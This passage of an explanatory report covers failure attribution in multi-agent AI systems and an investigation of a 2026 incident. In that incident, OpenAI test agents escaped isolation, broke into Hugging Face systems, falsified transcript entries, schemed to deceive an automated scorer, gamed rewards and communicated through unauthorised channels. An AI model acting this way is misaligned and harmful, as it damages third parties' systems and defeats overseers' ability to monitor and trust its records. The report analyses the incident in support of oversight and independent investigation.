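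The records also omit information needed to find the step. Who&When shows what each agent wrote but not what it received. In the loan example, such a record would show the reader reporting an income of €4,000 but not the payslip, so nobody could tell whether the reader had misread it or the employer had made a mistake. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined all 184 runs and concluded that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21 per cent of the failures from the agents' outputs alone.

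TraceElephant, a benchmark published in April 2026, contains 220 failed runs from three systems, on tasks that include answering research questions and repairing software. For each step, the record includes the agent's instructions, the messages it received, its output and any available tool results. The benchmark also includes working copies of the systems, so an investigator can change a step and run the rest again.

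The best method that only read the records was an agent that searched them with software tools. It correctly named the agent at fault in 65.9 per cent of cases and the step at fault in 30.3 per cent. Its accuracy fell when Chen and colleagues removed information, as the table shows. The metadata describe the task and the system's setup.

| Information available | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete record | 66% | 30% |
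| Without metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

Losing this information hindered the search for the step more than the search for the agent. An investigator can often guess the agent from the division of labour. For example, a wrong income figure probably came from the agent that reads the documents. To find the step, the investigator has to know what information that agent received each time it acted.

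Replaying the runs helped only slightly. A method that proposed likely steps, reran the system from those points and checked what changed reached 33.3 per cent, three percentage points more than reading the records. Without the correct answer to the original task, it reached 27.6 per cent. These figures are lower than the newest results on Who&When, but Chen and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier on different runs, so the comparison does not show that full records make the problem harder.

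### Information that a model does not report

Zheng and colleagues asked whether a model that names the wrong step might still contain the information needed to find the right one. They recorded the internal activations of seven small open models, with up to 7 billion parameters, as each model read a failed run. They then trained a linear probe, a simple formula that turns the activations at each step into a score, and took the step with the highest score as the probe's answer.

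The probes did far better than the models' own answers. With the best of three prompting methods, Qwen 7B named the right step in 14.3 per cent of the short runs and 7.1 per cent of the long ones, while the probe found it in 47.6 and 28.6 per cent. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

That name is a little too strong, because the probe learned from runs with labelled errors and may have picked up regularities in the benchmark, such as where in a run the labelled step usually falls. A second experiment is more persuasive because it changed the models' own answers. The researchers identified components that tended to focus on the failing step and connected them to components that help produce the answer. This raised Qwen 7B's accuracy to 30.2 per cent on short runs and 10.7 per cent on long ones. But they also used labelled runs to choose the components.

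The best commercial models still beat every probe by answering the question directly. They may have a similar gap, but Zheng and colleagues could not test this because they had no access to those models' activations.

### Whether a single decisive error exists

All these scores count only one answer per run as correct, but TraceElephant's annotators did not always agree on that answer. When they first labelled the runs independently, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. They settled uncertain cases by discussion. A method that disagrees with the final label may therefore have made the same judgement as one of the experts.

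The definition of the decisive step also differs between benchmarks. In TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues define it as the point at which failure becomes inevitable, given what each agent was supposed to do. If an agent invents a fact and a later agent assigned to verify facts accepts it, they blame the verifier, because the system could still have recovered until then. If the bank had told its checker to compare every figure with the original documents, the decisive step would be the checker's step 5 under TraceElephant's rule, but the reader's step 2 under the formula for t*.

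Neither answer is wrong, and the bank should probably repair both agents. But the choice matters if two companies supplied them and the bank wants one to pay compensation, because the rule for labeling the data then helps decide which company is responsible.

In other runs, the formula identifies no decisive error. If the reader had also wrongly reported three missed payments at step 3, the run would contain two serious mistakes, but correcting either one alone would still leave the applicant below the cut-off, as when the bank's data feed and the credit agency were both at fault.

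Agents can also behave differently each time they run. If correcting step 2 led to an approval in 14 of 20 reruns, an investigator would have to decide whether that was often enough to call the step decisive. The chance of success may also fall a little at each of several steps, so that no single step is decisive. Reporting how much each correction raises the chance of success would be more informative than naming one step.

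Finally, the task itself may be impossible. If the bank asked its agents to verify an applicant's income but gave them no documents, no agent could do so correctly, and the fault would lie in the assignment.

### What investigators need to know

Even a correct label does not explain why the error occurred, and each possible cause needs a different repair. The reader agent may have misread the payslip because its training included few payslips, because the payslip had a misleading heading, or because it misinterpreted the planner's instructions.

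*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes of a harmful incident into three types. System factors come from how developers built and trained the agent. Contextual factors come from its surroundings, such as a web page containing hidden instructions. Cognitive factors are errors in how the agent handled the task, such as misunderstanding a request.

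They argue that to tell these apart, investigators need logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools it used. Public incident reports usually lack the most useful material, such as the agent's chain of thought or browsing history, because it may be sensitive. They recommend that developers and the organisations that use agents keep this information and give it to investigators on request.

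### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some of the agents altered the records of their own actions. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. The same day, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published an account of the agents' behaviour prepared with a researcher from Redwood Research.

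METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes unusually good access for outsiders. Two METR employees and the Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and unedited chain of thought, and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents improvised. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

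The investigation also had considerable limits. OpenAI set the investigation period, from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions about what the agents did, what they reasoned and how they worked together. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident and the origin of the behaviour in training. The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

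### How the investigators tested their evidence

OpenAI initially provided an incomplete set of about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much was missing, METR took a random sample of messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. It could find the author of only 3 of the 15 messages about Hugging Face. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

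For the third visit, OpenAI supplied a broader set of transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators repeated the test with 100 random messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that wrote each one and found a likely or certain author for another 6. They concluded that the transcripts now covered slightly more than 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

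This test is a good model for other investigations. A company that selects the evidence may unintentionally leave out something important, and an outsider who sees only the selection cannot tell. Here, METR could check the first record against a second, the message board. The check was still limited, because OpenAI supplied both records and METR could not search OpenAI's systems directly.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these times from moments when an agent had looked up the time. When they tested this method on known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but one was wrong by about nine hours. An error that large could reverse the apparent order of two events and make an effect look like a cause.

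### What the records supported

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. Around 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public.

Context clearly mattered. The test's makers had accidentally included many tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Correcting any single step would not have let an agent with an impossible task succeed honestly.

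The agents also mistakenly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had reached their answers, and many of them worked on ways to deceive it. METR understands that OpenAI had not included such a check.

The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online, while METR concludes that they seemed to want to learn how the scorer worked more than to steal answers. Keeping solutions away from agents would address the motive OpenAI describes, but agents trying to deceive a scorer might still look for ways to do so.

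METR based its conclusion on a closer reading of the agents' reasoning, though that reasoning may not accurately reflect why they acted. OpenAI had the advantage of also seeing earlier events. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so it could not respond to this difference.

### Unreliable records and unreliable readers

Agents had created false entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but warned that they could have missed more skilful alterations. They found no case in which an agent had successfully rewritten an earlier part of its transcript. Technical resets had also erased some activity.

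OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This could be consistent with METR's finding if those logs are separate from the transcripts METR received. If they are the same, one of the two statements must be wrong. An independent investigator with direct access to the logs and the transcripts could compare them to settle the question.

No human could have read all the transcripts in the time available, because most were very long and many ran to millions of tokens. METR therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages and made mistakes the investigators did not notice for some time. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt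 the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which could make its conduct seem more innocent than it was.

The investigators could not rule out that their automated analysts had deliberately misled them, although they saw no evidence of it. Using a model from another developer would have reduced this risk, but automated analysts still make mistakes when attributing failures, even on runs of a few dozen steps.

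Some of the investigators' conclusions depended more on the analysts than others did. The investigators could count the messages in the record with ordinary software and read individual quotations themselves. Their impressions of how well the agents cooperated, or how honestly the agents reasoned, relied much more on examples that the analysts had chosen.

### Whether the behaviour came from training

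METR could not investigate this question under its agreement, so the evidence comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI used automated reviews of past chains of thought to search millions of training and test runs for similar behaviour. It found that models had received rewards for cheating and for using parts of their environment that developers had not meant them to use. In one case, an agent that had to recreate software without seeing the original gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward.

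Such behaviour became more common during training runs that contributed to the research model. Agents had also learned to communicate through improvised channels. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing information they should have kept separate, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this came from training that rewarded agents for working together through an official tool.

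This explanation is plausible, and what earned rewards closely resembles what happened in July. But OpenAI does not report retraining the model without those rewards to see whether the behaviour disappeared. Xiao and Aranguri ran this kind of test when they traced a fault in OLMo 2 to its preference data. Without such a test, it is unclear whether the rewards were the main cause, one of several, or a sign of a tendency that the model had already acquired elsewhere.

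In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. This suggests that the test conditions mattered a great deal, but it does not explain why the model had the tendency.

People also made decisions that an investigator would want to examine. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked a security alert to agents using an improvised message board during an earlier run of the same test, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. An investigation that looked only for a faulty step by an agent would miss this decision. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. METR could not assess OpenAI's response under the terms of its agreement.

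### The case for independent investigations

METR had called for a different kind of investigation before it began this one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to record incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. The table compares the access METR asked for with the access it had at OpenAI.

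| What METR asked for | What it had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main research model |
| Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct events | Transcripts covering slightly over 90 per cent of activity on the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None |
| Retraining with parts of the data removed, for the most thorough investigations | None |
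| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

Security is the strongest objection to wider access. OpenAI had good reason to restrict access to a model that had just taken part in an attack, and it told METR that its own researchers could not use the model either. But the restriction ruled out the most direct test, which was to change one condition, such as replacing the impossible tasks, and run the model again. An encrypted copy at least preserves the evidence, and OpenAI could later let investigators use it in a more secure environment that someone outside the company has checked.

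Cost is a weaker objection for an incident this serious. OpenAI gave METR free computing, and METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth in six days. Retraining a large model without part of its data could cost much more. No company could afford that for every agent that misreads a payslip, but METR proposes deep investigations only for the worst incidents. Investigators could also run smaller experiments first and retrain the model only after finding a likely cause.

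Companies also want to protect trade secrets. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it allowed only thirty quotations from the agents' reasoning. It also withheld some details of how the research model was trained and used. Readers would need those details to judge the explanation based on training. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, the removed material was not important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, though that is better than having only the company's assurance.

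This arrangement also puts pressure on the investigator. METR took no payment for the work, but it needs companies to keep inviting it. It acknowledges that it worried about discouraging companies from allowing future investigations, and that this worry influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. A public body with legal powers, like the NTSB, would not need an invitation. It could also examine training records in confidence, much as European courts and data protection authorities can examine a credit agency's trade secrets without publishing them.
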